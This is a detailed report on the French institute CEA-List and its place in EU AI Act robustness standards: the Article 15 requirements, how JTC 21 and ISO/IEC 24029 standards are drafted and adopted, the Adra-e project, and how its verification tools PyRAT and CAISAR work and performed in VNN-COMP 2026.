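# CEA-List, AI standards and conformity with the EU AI Act

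## The AI Act's robustness requirement and the bodies that write its standards

CEA-List is the institute for smart digital systems of the CEA, the French public research body that began as the country's atomic energy commission. Its laboratories are at Paris-Saclay, south of Paris. The institute has long worked on safety-critical software. With the French computing institute Inria, it built Frama-C, a platform for proving that C programs behave as specified. CEA-List dates its work on trusted AI to 2017 and now runs three industrial research programmes on AI, with applications in manufacturing, transport, health and cybersecurity. It develops tools that prove properties of neural networks, and it says it takes part in the European and international committees that write AI standards.

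Those committees have unusual weight in Europe because the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets out what a risky AI system must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. One of the Act's requirements is robustness, a system's ability to maintain its performance when inputs or conditions change.

### What Article 15 requires

Apart from its outright bans, the Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, and the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. Under these laws, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*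 (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, tightened the notion of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only adds convenience or tunes performance has no safety function.

For both groups, Article 15(1) requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's life. Article 15(3) requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

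Article 15(4) requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings, including through contact with people and other systems. Redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan, is one permitted way to achieve this robustness. Systems that keep learning after release also need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later training. Article 15(5) covers deliberate attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists among them the poisoning of training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err.

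None of these paragraphs sets a numerical threshold. On measurement, *Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) only has the Commission work with metrology and benchmarking bodies to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks. For a vision component in a surgical robot, Article 15 doesn't specify which changes of lighting it has to tolerate, how far an image may shift before the output may change, how many failures in ten thousand would be too many, or whether tests are enough. The vagueness is reasonable, since no single threshold could suit both a surgical robot and a program that marks exams, but somebody still has to choose the thresholds.

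The Act also uses terms differently from machine-learning researchers, who usually treat adversarial examples as a robustness problem, whereas the Act places them under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a paper from the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability, tries to bridge this gap by treating both requirements as demands for resilience against disruptions of performance. The split is awkward for a laboratory that works on proofs, because a proof that no small change to an image can alter its classification covers both accidental noise and hostile tampering, as long as they stay within the stated size. The same result could therefore bear on two paragraphs of Article 15 and two separate standards.

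A high-risk AI system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on products with digital elements, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers that part. No similar rule exists for robustness.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The EU has written much of its product law this way since 1985. Legislation sets "essential requirements" and European standards supply the technical details, according to a reply from the European Commission to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

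The process starts with a formal request from the European Commission. The Commission sent its first request on AI to CEN, the general European standards organisation, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, in May 2023, before the Act was final. Two years later it replaced that request with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). Both requests cover the same ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

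The request's only specific instruction on robustness is that the standards must "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(4). For accuracy, by contrast, the Commission defined the term and asked for metrics tailored to certain kinds of system where justified. The legislator did not set a robustness metric, so the task of defining one passed to the committee.

Under the request's general conditions, standards must include, where applicable, methods for verification and testing and "objectively verifiable criteria". They must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as technical capability that practitioners accept as good practice. This need not include research "still in an experimental stage". Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, would therefore probably have to be accepted practice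 for a given kind of network before a standard could require it.

JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. According to CEN-CENELEC, it has over 300 experts from more than 20 countries, divided into five working groups, including one on engineering and one on cybersecurity. Commission officials attend the meetings (seven had registered when the Commission answered the Ombudsman) and comment on drafts, but they do not write them or vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts that existed at the time.

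Each standard includes an Annex Z, a table that links its clauses to the legal requirements they cover. The annex must also list the relevant requirements that the standard leaves out or only partly covers.

A finished draft goes to the national standards bodies, first for an enquiry, in which they comment and vote, and then normally for a formal vote on the final text. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened this process for the delayed AI standards, so that a draft may go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Skipping the formal vote saves time but removes the national bodies' last chance to reject a text.

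Even then, the standard has no special legal effect until the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Before doing so, the Commission checks that the standard satisfies the Act and the Commission's own request. For AI, it has chosen to do this with its own staff instead of outside consultants. Once the reference is published, a high-risk system that follows the standard is presumed under Article 40 of the Act to conform to the requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities "to disprove conformity". A member state or the European Parliament can still object formally, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

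Standards written on this basis are called harmonised standards, and they remain voluntary. A provider that does not follow them gets no presumption of conformity and must describe in detail, in its technical documentation, how its own solutions meet the Act's requirements. This is a real burden for a small company, but it allows a company with strong evidence of its own, such as a proof, to use that evidence instead.

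### How an expert's proposal reaches a standard

Experts enter JTC 21 through their national standards body, which in France is AFNOR. A researcher might want a clause on proving stability, the property that an output stays the same for all specified perturbations of an input. The researcher would first take the proposal to AFNOR's AI committee, where French companies, laboratories and public bodies work out a common position. AFNOR can then appoint the researcher to a JTC 21 working group to argue for the wording among experts from other countries. It can also submit the wording as a French comment during an enquiry. When the draft goes to a vote, AFNOR votes on behalf of France.

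AFNOR also provides access to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee that writes international AI standards. Its work includes the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks.

Each committee produces consensus texts with no individual authors, so outsiders can rarely trace a clause to a laboratory. They also cannot easily find out who took part in the drafting. In May 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. The group complained to the Ombudsman, arguing that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that rules with legal effect should be drafted openly. The Commission maintained that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity and that it has no power to dictate the technical content of standards.

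The European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but stressed the importance of transparency. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice of 27 November, addresses the same problem. For CEA-List, this means that committee membership is evidence of access but much weaker evidence of influence over any particular clause.

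An international standard can become a European one. The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, and similar arrangements for electrotechnical standards, allow the European bodies to refer to an international text, work on it in parallel or adopt it whole. Once they adopt it, every national member, including AFNOR, must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

Adoption alone does not give a presumption of conformity, however. The Commission's request allows harmonised standards to build on ISO and IEC texts only where these are compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, did not meet this condition. According to the Commission, its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so JTC 21 had to write a new standard. An international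 robustness standard would have to meet the same condition.

### Who assesses conformity

Article 43 of the Act sets out who checks a high-risk system before it goes on sale. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this itself through a procedure called internal control. The provider examines its own quality management system and technical documentation, and declares that the system conforms. No outside reviewer has to see the robustness evidence at this stage, though the authorities can ask for it later.

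The rules are stricter for biometric systems. A provider that has applied harmonised standards in full may choose between internal control and a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it generally has to use a notified body.

AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure of the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. The 2026 amendments clarified that high-risk status does not by itself require assessment by a notified body. If the product law lets a manufacturer choose a procedure based on harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still choose it. The amendments also let notified bodies that already work under a product law assess the AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026 while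 they seek designation under the AI Act.

### The amended timetable and the first standard

Drafting has run far behind schedule. The first request set a deadline of April 2025, and the second allowed barely ten weeks, until 31 August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, shows that CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines.

The EU responded by postponing parts of the law. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 cites the late standards among its reasons, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products covered by Annex I apply from 2 August 2028 instead of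 2 August 2027.

The standards system may change in the meantime, because the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of the industry group OpenForum Europe. The AI request, as adopted, expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first high-risk rules apply.

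One standard, EN 18286:2026, has completed the whole process. It specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it on 30 July as the first standard in support of the Act. The Commission then published its reference in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October. The Commission announced the publication on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

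EN 18286 corresponds to Article 17 of the Act, which concerns how a provider organises its procedures, responsibilities and monitoring after sale. A company could follow EN 18286 fully and still not know how much noise its model must withstand. That is a matter for the robustness standard, which was still in development in October 2026.

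## CEA-List's part in committees and national programmes

The main evidence that CEA sits on AI standards committees is one sentence by François Terrier, who became CEA-List's director of programmes in 2022. In *No Trust without regulation!*, a text for two invited talks in summer 2023, Terrier (2023) mentioned CEA's "participation in ISO and CEN/CENELEC committees". He added that CEA was working in the EU project Adra-e to monitor AI standards and regulations and make recommendations about them.

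Terrier set up CEA's programme on trustworthy AI, so his claim of membership is probably sound, but he named no experts, working groups or draft standards. He was writing about CEA as a whole, which has many interests outside computing, though the context suggests he meant JTC 21 and SC 42.

The amount of work that committee members do can vary widely. In 2026, Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government site on standards and quality, counted 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. For SC 42, it counted 39 standards and 49 projects across 12 working groups. One expert might spend years drafting a robustness standard while another reads a few texts and sends an occasional comment, and CEA could fairly call both participants.

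Some of this work is close to CEA-List's own research. SC 42 has a joint working group with the IEC on functional safety, the part of a system's safety that depends on its control equipment working correctly. CEA-List has studied how to identify the hazards of AI-based systems and how to specify their operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. JTC 21 published a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI in 2025, and Terrier listed AI that needs less data, computation and energy among the longer-term research challenges. But he did not connect CEA with the working group or the report, and the overlap in subjects does not show that CEA-List took part in either.

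The same caution applies to ISO/IEC 24029, the international series on the robustness of neural networks. It is the series closest to CEA-List's work on proofs, but its editor is Arnault Ioualalen of the company Numalis. The editor maintains the draft and adds the changes the group agrees on. CEA-List researchers may have commented on the drafts through AFNOR, but the documented leading role belongs to Numalis.

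### The Grand Défi: Confiance.ai and AFNOR

The French government links research on trustworthy AI to standards through one of its "Grands Défis" (grand challenges), which it funds to encourage breakthrough innovations. This challenge aims to make AI systems secure, reliable and fit for certification. *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA*, a joint report by the standards body AFNOR and Hub France IA, an association for the French AI sector, describes how the work is divided. A consortium called Confiance.ai develops methods and tools, while AFNOR is responsible for writing a national standardisation strategy, increasing French influence over standards that matter to France, and involving companies and researchers in drafting standards.

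CEA was a partner in Confiance.ai, which Terrier credited with helping to build a common approach to the safe use of AI in industry. This places CEA on the technical side of the Grand Défi. A method from Confiance.ai could still become part of a standard, but someone would have to take it to AFNOR's committee and persuade the other members. Terrier did not describe CEA-List doing this.

The European Trustworthy AI Association has since taken up the work of Confiance.ai. With Responsible AI UK, a British research programme, it produced *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on lessons from Confiance.ai and on an international workshop in April 2025. The paper covers practice, co-design, accountability and governance, so its scope is much wider than robustness. CEA-List's role in the association is less clear than CEA's place in the original consortium.

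Accounts differ on when AFNOR published its strategic roadmap. AFNOR's report with Hub France IA gives March 2021, a month before the Commission proposed the AI Act and two years before it requested standards. AFNOR now presents the roadmap's priorities as a response to that request, but it must have made this connection later. If the date is right, France was organising its experts before the AI Act was proposed.

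AFNOR and Hub France IA also claim that France leads some of the European work and is influencing standards on the characteristics of trustworthy AI and on a catalogue of risks. These claims concern France as a whole and come from the body whose job is to increase French influence, so they are no basis for crediting CEA-List with either text.

The two organisations also tried to widen the pool of French participants. In October 2022 they started a 16-month awareness project, and by April 2023 they had held nine online sessions with 251 attendances in total. The sessions covered risk, ethics, compliance, law and the environmental impact of AI, but none was specifically about robustness or mathematical proof. Participants rated AI users' knowledge of standards as nil. Suppliers worried that small firms could hardly afford to buy standards and put them into practice.

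This probably favours CEA-List, because a public institute with permanent research staff can keep someone on a committee for years, while a start-up may struggle even to follow the drafts.

### What Adra-e did on standards

Adra-e, the project Terrier mentioned, ran from July 2022 to June 2025. University of Galway's *Adra-e project* lists 13 partners, including CEA, Inria, Siemens and Dublin City University. The partners supported Adra, the association that represents companies and researchers in a partnership with the European Commission on AI, data and robotics. The project's coordination work consisted of holding events, mapping organisations and preparing recommendations.

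*The EU Standardisation Booster*, a slide presentation by Ray Walshe of Dublin City University (Walshe, 2022), described the project's original plans for standards. They included an expert group and an online observatory that would track standards first in Europe and then internationally. Walshe expected the expert group's support to affect about 50 documents, with a focus on harmonised standards, and the project to analyse 30% of new standards.

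The project's advisory board of eight outside experts first met in December 2023. According to *Advisory Board recommendations 1* (Habert, 2024), the board asked for a report on all relevant existing standards. The board also warned that nobody yet knew how AI audits would work and that no standards for them existed, which left developers unsure how assessors would judge their systems.

By the board's second meeting, in October 2024, Dublin City University was leading the standards work and restructuring it. El Haddad (2024) recorded in *Advisory Board recommendations* that the work's focus had "changed significantly over the past year" and that the partners were preparing an amendment to the project. They planned to add a task connected with Adra's group on trustworthy and explainable AI. The team asked the board no questions about standards because the plans were unfinished.

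At the final meeting, in May 2025, the partners presented five products. *Advisory Board Recommendations 3* (El Haddad and Richard-Lechat, 2025) lists a method for writing research agendas, a programme of events, an information centre, a map of the sector and a set of communication tools, but not the standards observatory.

A month later the work was still incomplete. Rybacki (2025), in *Adra-e Sustainability Report*, wrote that the partners had significantly changed the main standards deliverables and their delivery dates. Adra would put a standards repository and a landscape analysis on its website "once finalised". *AI, Data and Robotics ecosystem*, on the Commission's research database CORDIS, lists network building through monthly online meetings as the standards work between January 2024 and June 2025. It does not give the number of documents influenced, for which the planned figure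 was 50. The repository may have appeared after the project ended, but it would be hard to show from monthly meetings that the project had influenced 50 documents.

Rybacki also said that Adra planned to sell companies compliance advice, especially developers of high-risk systems, and later to license templates and self-assessment tools. It also planned to formalise its links with JTC 21 and appoint four liaison officers to represent it in technical committees. In 2023 Terrier had described Adra-e as working in close coordination with CEN and CENELEC. The plan to formalise links suggests that any such coordination was still partly informal when the project ended two years later.

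### The trust label

Adra-e also worked on a label that would tell buyers and users whether they could trust an AI product. Fatemeh Ahmadi Zeleti of the University of Galway wrote the first report, *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023). She compared cross-sector labels and certificates already in use and checked how far each one covered the AI Act's requirements. Fourteen member states, including France, had called for more self-certification of this kind. In the second report, Adra-e gave recommendations and described self-regulation as complementing the Commission's efforts, not replacing them.

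Accounts differ on how far the label got. CORDIS lists "Selection of the AI Trust label" among the project's achievements, which suggests that the partners had chosen one. Rybacki described a framework for a label and concluded that Europe needed a single general-purpose one. By June 2025 the initiative had moved to an independent body, the Trustworthy AI Alliance, because Adra had little capacity to lead it. The label's regulatory purpose was to help with systems that are not high-risk. It would not give a provider the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

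CEA had no credited part in the first label report, whose two reviewers came from Inria and Galway.

### What CEA did in Adra-e

CEA's clearest role in the project was organising conferences. It led the task responsible for the European Convergence Summits, which brought researchers, companies and policymakers together. Christophe Leroux of CEA was first author of *Summit report 2* (Leroux, Bante and colleagues, 2025), which covers the second summit, held in Brussels on 9 April 2025. *Summit report 2* describes sessions on how AI, data and robotics could make civil security, industry, defence and healthcare more resilient. The recommendations included risk-based regulation and ethical standards, but the summit was a policy discussion and did not draft technical requirements. Leroux also won a seat on Adra's board, according to PAL Robotics' *The AI, Data and Robotics Association*. This gave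 CEA a voice in the association that was to inherit the standards work.

The project's papers list a second CEA employee, Chokri Mraidha, as a reviewer of the *Data and IP management plan* (2024) by Habert, Zazzeri and Geurts and of the advisory board reports of February and November 2024. These are administrative documents, so his reviews are weak evidence of work on standards.

The lists of reviewers suggest that CEA may have had a larger role early on. In February 2024, Mraidha's fellow reviewers came from Inria, the German AI research centre DFKI, Galway, Amsterdam and Adra. These organisations led the other parts of the project, and Dublin City University had no reviewer. A Dublin reviewer had joined by November, and Mraidha was no longer on the list in June 2025. These changes would be consistent with CEA leading the standards work first and then handing it to Dublin. But Walshe, who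 presented the plan in 2022, was already from Dublin, and Habert did not say who was in charge in early 2024. CEA is on record as having led the summits, but it can only be said to have possibly led the standards work.

### Why individual influence is hard to trace

Even a very active CEA-List expert could leave little public trace, because AFNOR submits French comments under its own name and standards do not list their authors. Working drafts stay inside the committees, so outsiders cannot see when a clause changed, let alone who asked for the change. Researchers who want to know how the drafting went have to ask the participants, as Mélanie Gornet did when she interviewed JTC 21 experts for her 2025 thesis.

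Lauriane Aufrant's profile on the website of StandICT.eu, an EU programme that funds standards work, links her to an international standard on AI logging and to JTC 21 projects on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. Aufrant also wrote that JTC 21 did not seem to have enough experts to meet the Commission's request, and that she had begun recruiting and training new ones. With so few people for so many texts, one well-prepared specialist in neural-network verification could have a real effect on a robustness clause. The shortage makes it more plausible that CEA-List has had some influence, but does not prove it.

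The European Ombudsman's call for more transparency could help if it leads to experts' employers and working groups being published. The Commission says it has no such records, so the information would probably have to come from CEN, CENELEC or national bodies such as AFNOR. Such a list would show which groups CEA-List had joined, but to attribute a particular clause, outsiders would also need the comments on each draft and the committee's decisions on them. CEA-List could disclose its own participation by publishing the names of its experts and the projects they work on, as Aufrant has done.

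## How CEA-List's verification methods relate to the international robustness standards

CEA-List's researchers have published far more about their tools than about their committee work. Their papers allow a direct comparison of the institute's methods with the ISO/IEC 24029 series.

### Terrier's argument for proofs

Terrier explained the reasoning behind the tools in his 2023 text, arguing that nobody can certify any level of safety without regulation and standards, however critical the system, and that AI developers had paid too little attention to both. In aerospace, rail and nuclear power, engineers can trace each value in a conventional program back to the requirement that produced it. They can rarely do this for a neural network, partly because its developers seldom formally specify what it should do.

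Terrier considered testing fundamental but unsatisfactory, because there are a huge number of possible inputs and engineers struggle to define how many of them a test set covers. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 colour values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits. Tests can estimate how often a network fails on such images, but can't check every image.

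Formal methods can sometimes cover the whole set at once. Terrier recalled that in 1979 three prominent computer scientists declared program verification "bound to fail", yet certification processes in aeronautics, rail and nuclear power now recommend it. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because many neural networks lack the specification that critical software usually has. Terrier therefore distinguished three cases.

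Symbolic AI consists of rules and constraints with an exact mathematical meaning, so tools can analyse it directly. This is difficult because there are so many rules, and often nobody has specified what the whole system should do. Terrier wanted developers and verification specialists to work together from the start, and mentioned CEA's Colibri tool as part of this approach.

Some learned systems do have a formal specification, especially in control. Terrier's example was ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose neural networks take in physical quantities such as distance and speed. One requirement is that when another aircraft is distant and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed value. A verifier can check this for every combination of distances and speeds that fits this description, though with so many cases the check takes a lot of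 computation. A simulator can sometimes serve as the specification too.

Other learned systems, such as image classifiers, have no such specification, because nobody can define a pedestrian as a formula over pixels. Engineers instead specify perturbations, such as a range for each input value or a change in brightness, and try to prove that the decision stays the same. Terrier reported that CEA had used both property checks and robustness analysis in an industrial case with Technip Energies.

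### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

Part 1 of the series, a 2021 technical report, gives an overview of ways to assess robustness. Part 2, published by ISO/IEC (2023), covers formal methods. SC 42 prepared it in collaboration with JTC 21 under the Vienna Agreement, so the European committee had a formal link to the text before publication. Part 3 covers statistical methods. Its text in ISO/IEC (2025), dated 8 December 2025, is a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote.

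Part 2 describes a three-step procedure in which the assessor builds an exact model of the network, states a requirement mathematically, and applies a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The methods include solvers, model checking and abstract interpretation, the technique CEA-List uses. The requirement applies to a domain, which is a set of possible inputs with stated attributes. For a face detector, one attribute might be a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels.

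ISO/IEC defines four properties that an assessor can check:

- **Stability** is the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change.
- **Sensitivity** is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. An assessor might want to show, for instance, that an estimated distance never shifts by more than a metre.
- **Relevance** ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. An expert could use it to check whether a tumour detector responds to tissue or to a label in the corner of the scan.
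- **Reachability** concerns whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states in its environment, such as a collision.

For a classifier, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, define local robustness in a way that matches stability around one input. With N(x) as the class that the network gives to input x, the property is:

N(x′) = N(x₀) for every x′ such that ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

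Here x₀ is the original input, and the expression on the right means that no single input value changes by more than ε. An assessor can fix ε and check whether the property holds, or look for the largest ε at which it does. The draft of Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2022) required a stability criterion to specify the input domain, the output space and the expected property, and to cover the whole domain, which a set of test examples cannot do.

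Part 2's distinction between local and global properties corresponds closely to Terrier's two kinds of learned system. Global properties hold for all possible inputs. ISO/IEC gives the example of air traffic collision avoidance, where engineers can specify such properties because the inputs have a clear meaning. Local properties concern variations of one sample, such as a picture of a car rotated by up to 5 degrees, and the guarantee does not extend to other pictures. The series covers only neural networks, so it excludes symbolic AI.

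### How PyRAT proves stability

CEA has been developing PyRAT, the Python Reachability Assessment Tool, since 2019. The tool is closed-source, but researchers can get a free academic licence. Its method, abstract interpretation, follows a set of inputs through a neural network instead of one input at a time. Computing the exact set of outputs is generally too hard, so PyRAT computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. If every output in the larger set is acceptable, so is every real output.

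A very small network shows the steps. It has two inputs and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the system accepts an input if y is above 0.5. At x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, the two terms are 1.0 and 0.2, so y = 0.8 and the system accepts. An assessor wants to know whether it still accepts when x₁ and x₂ each change by up to 0.1.

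The simplest approach keeps a separate interval for every quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 0.4. Subtracting the second interval from the first puts y between 0.4 and 1.2. Part of that range is below 0.5, so the result is inconclusive.

But y cannot really fall to 0.4. That would require x₁ to be 0.5 in the sum and 0.7 in the difference at the same time. Intervals lose this connection, so PyRAT also uses zonotopes, shapes that record which variables the quantities share. The inputs become x₁ = 0.6 + 0.1a and x₂ = 0.4 + 0.1b, where a and b can each take any value from −1 to 1. Neither the sum nor the difference can be negative here, so both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged and x₁ cancels out:

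y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ = 0.8 + 0.2b

The output therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.0, which proves stability for every permitted change.

The property is false for changes of up to 0.2, because at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, y is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the system rejects the input. PyRAT uses random points and adversarial attacks to look for such counterexamples before it starts the proof.

Changes of up to 0.14 are harder to verify. The system is still stable, because y never falls below 0.52, but x₁ − x₂ can now be negative, so the second ReLU is no longer a straight line. The usual zonotope approximation gives a lower bound of 0.48, just under the threshold. PyRAT can then split the problem in two, a technique called branch and bound. Where x₁ − x₂ is positive or zero, y equals 2x₂ and is at least 0.52. Where it is negative, the second term disappears and y equals x₁ + x₂, which is at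 least 0.72. Both lower bounds are above the threshold, so the property holds. The system is stable for any maximum change below 0.15, which answers the open-ended form of the question.

PyRAT reports "True", "False", "Unknown" or "Timeout". These verdicts fit Part 2's three outcomes, with the last two both counting as inconclusive.

Computers also round numbers, which could make a calculated bound slightly wrong. On an ordinary processor, PyRAT can round each operation in the most pessimistic direction so that the bound remains valid. Lemesle and colleagues note that PyRAT loses this guarantee on graphics processors (GPUs), which it needs for larger networks.

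### Proofs and statistical tests

The draft of Part 3 treats the same properties differently. One of its methods applies a perturbation to many test inputs and measures how often the system fails. The assessor must set a threshold beforehand, and the system counts as robust for that property if its failure rate is below the threshold.

This can lead to a different verdict from Part 2. In the small network above, changes of up to 0.151 per input are just large enough to cause some failures. If an assessor picks inputs evenly at random from that range, about 0.33% of them fail, and there is a 72% chance that 100 tests find no failure. With a threshold of 1%, the system would probably count as robust under the statistical method, although a counterexample shows that it isn't stable over the whole range. Which verdict is more useful depends on whether one rare failure matters and whether an attacker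 could search for it.

Statistical methods can also handle conditions that nobody knows how to express as a formula. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany and then used by Austrian speakers. An assessor can record Austrian speakers and measure the drop in performance, whereas a verifier would need a mathematical description of the accent. Formal methods require a detailed statement of the expected response, while some statistical methods capture it implicitly through the test data.

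Like Article 15 of the AI Act, however, Part 3 sets no numerical threshold. The draft requires the organisation to choose thresholds according to the task, domain and good practice, and to justify them in its documentation. A company could follow this method carefully and still have to argue with an assessor over whether a 1% threshold is acceptable.

### PyRAT's performance

Input size greatly affects how many properties PyRAT can decide. Lemesle and colleagues tested it on 186 properties of ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs. Using zonotopes alone, PyRAT proved 4 properties and disproved 13. With a more precise kind of zonotope and repeated splitting of the input ranges, it proved 138, disproved 47 and left one undecided. On 100 images from the CIFAR-100 dataset, its best method proved stability for 32, found counterexamples for 12 and left 56 undecided. The network used for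 those images had 2.5 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison of PyRAT with other tools. One of its nine authors, Julien Girard-Satabin, works at CEA-List. The organisers ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the regular track, and PyRAT came third. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, and the organisers rescaled the scores so that each of the 24 benchmarks had equal weight.

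| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

PyRAT solved 79% of the problems, and the winner solved 94%. It also came third in the extended track with 478 points, while α,β-CROWN scored 600. It had finished third in 2023 and second in 2024. Vibecheck, which overtook PyRAT, is a new tool that researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

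For standards work, PyRAT's lack of listed errors may matter more than its rank, because a wrong proof is worse than no proof. But PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU, and the results don't show how many of its 1,586 proofs included the guarantee against rounding errors. The test problems may also be unrepresentative. CEA-List argues on its web page *Verification of neural networks* that current test benches favour a narrow class of problems, far from what industrial users need.

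### How CAISAR connects several provers

CEA-List's other main tool, CAISAR, is an open-source platform that passes verification problems to separate tools. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *CAISAR* that no single verifier handles every problem efficiently, but several together can cover a growing number. The user describes the property once, in the WhyML language, and the platform translates it. By 2025, it could do this for nine tools, including PyRAT and α,β-CROWN (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025, *The CAISAR Platform*).

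The translation also addresses a gap between the property an engineer writes and the one a tool checks. Engineers state the ACAS Xu requirements in physical units, but the networks take rescaled numbers. If the rescaling is wrong, the proof covers the wrong inputs. CAISAR lets the user specify the rescaling and builds it into the network, so the verifier checks both together.

This has a drawback. In a test of ten ACAS Xu properties, PyRAT proved six in their usual rescaled form, but in physical units it proved only two and ran out of time on the other eight. In the same test, Maraboupy, the Python version of a verifier called Marabou, reported counterexamples to three properties in physical units where none should exist. It also contradicted Marabou on a fourth property in the usual form. An engineer with only one tool could easily have missed these discrepancies.

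CAISAR can also express properties of several networks at once, for example that a compressed network gives nearly the same output as the original. Proving such properties is harder. When Alberti and colleagues tried to verify that two networks' outputs always stayed within 0.125 of each other, every verifier timed out. The competition's specification language could not describe such properties at the time. The 2026 competition introduced a new version that can, and PyRAT now supports it.

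### How closely the tools match the standard

The match is closest for stability, which PyRAT checks almost exactly as Part 2 defines it. PyRAT's output bounds are also directly relevant to sensitivity. In the small network, they show that y stays between 0.6 and 1.0 when each input changes by up to 0.1.

Relevance is a weaker match. PyRAT estimates how much each input influences the result to decide which range to split next, whereas in Part 3 a person assesses relevance by judging whether the influences make sense. ISO/IEC warns that this judgement is subjective and hard to generalise from one input to another.

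"Reachability" means different things in PyRAT's name and in the standard. In PyRAT's name, it refers to the set of outputs that a network can produce in one pass. In the standard, it refers to the states that an agent can reach over time, as its decisions change its surroundings and therefore its next inputs. A proof about one ACAS Xu recommendation does not show that two aircraft will stay apart for the next minute. Two of PyRAT's competitors, CORA and NNV, can also analyse networks inside such control loops.

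None of this shows that CEA-List shaped the standard. Researchers developed abstract interpretation for conventional software long before anyone applied it to neural networks, and several other groups use it too.

The PyRAT paper describes a link with a different standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which covers machine learning in aviation. In a project with Airbus, CEA used PyRAT to verify ACAS Xu neural networks within their operational design domain. Airbus then produced a hybrid system that uses the networks where PyRAT has verified them, and presented an approach to certifying the system under ED-324/ARP6983.

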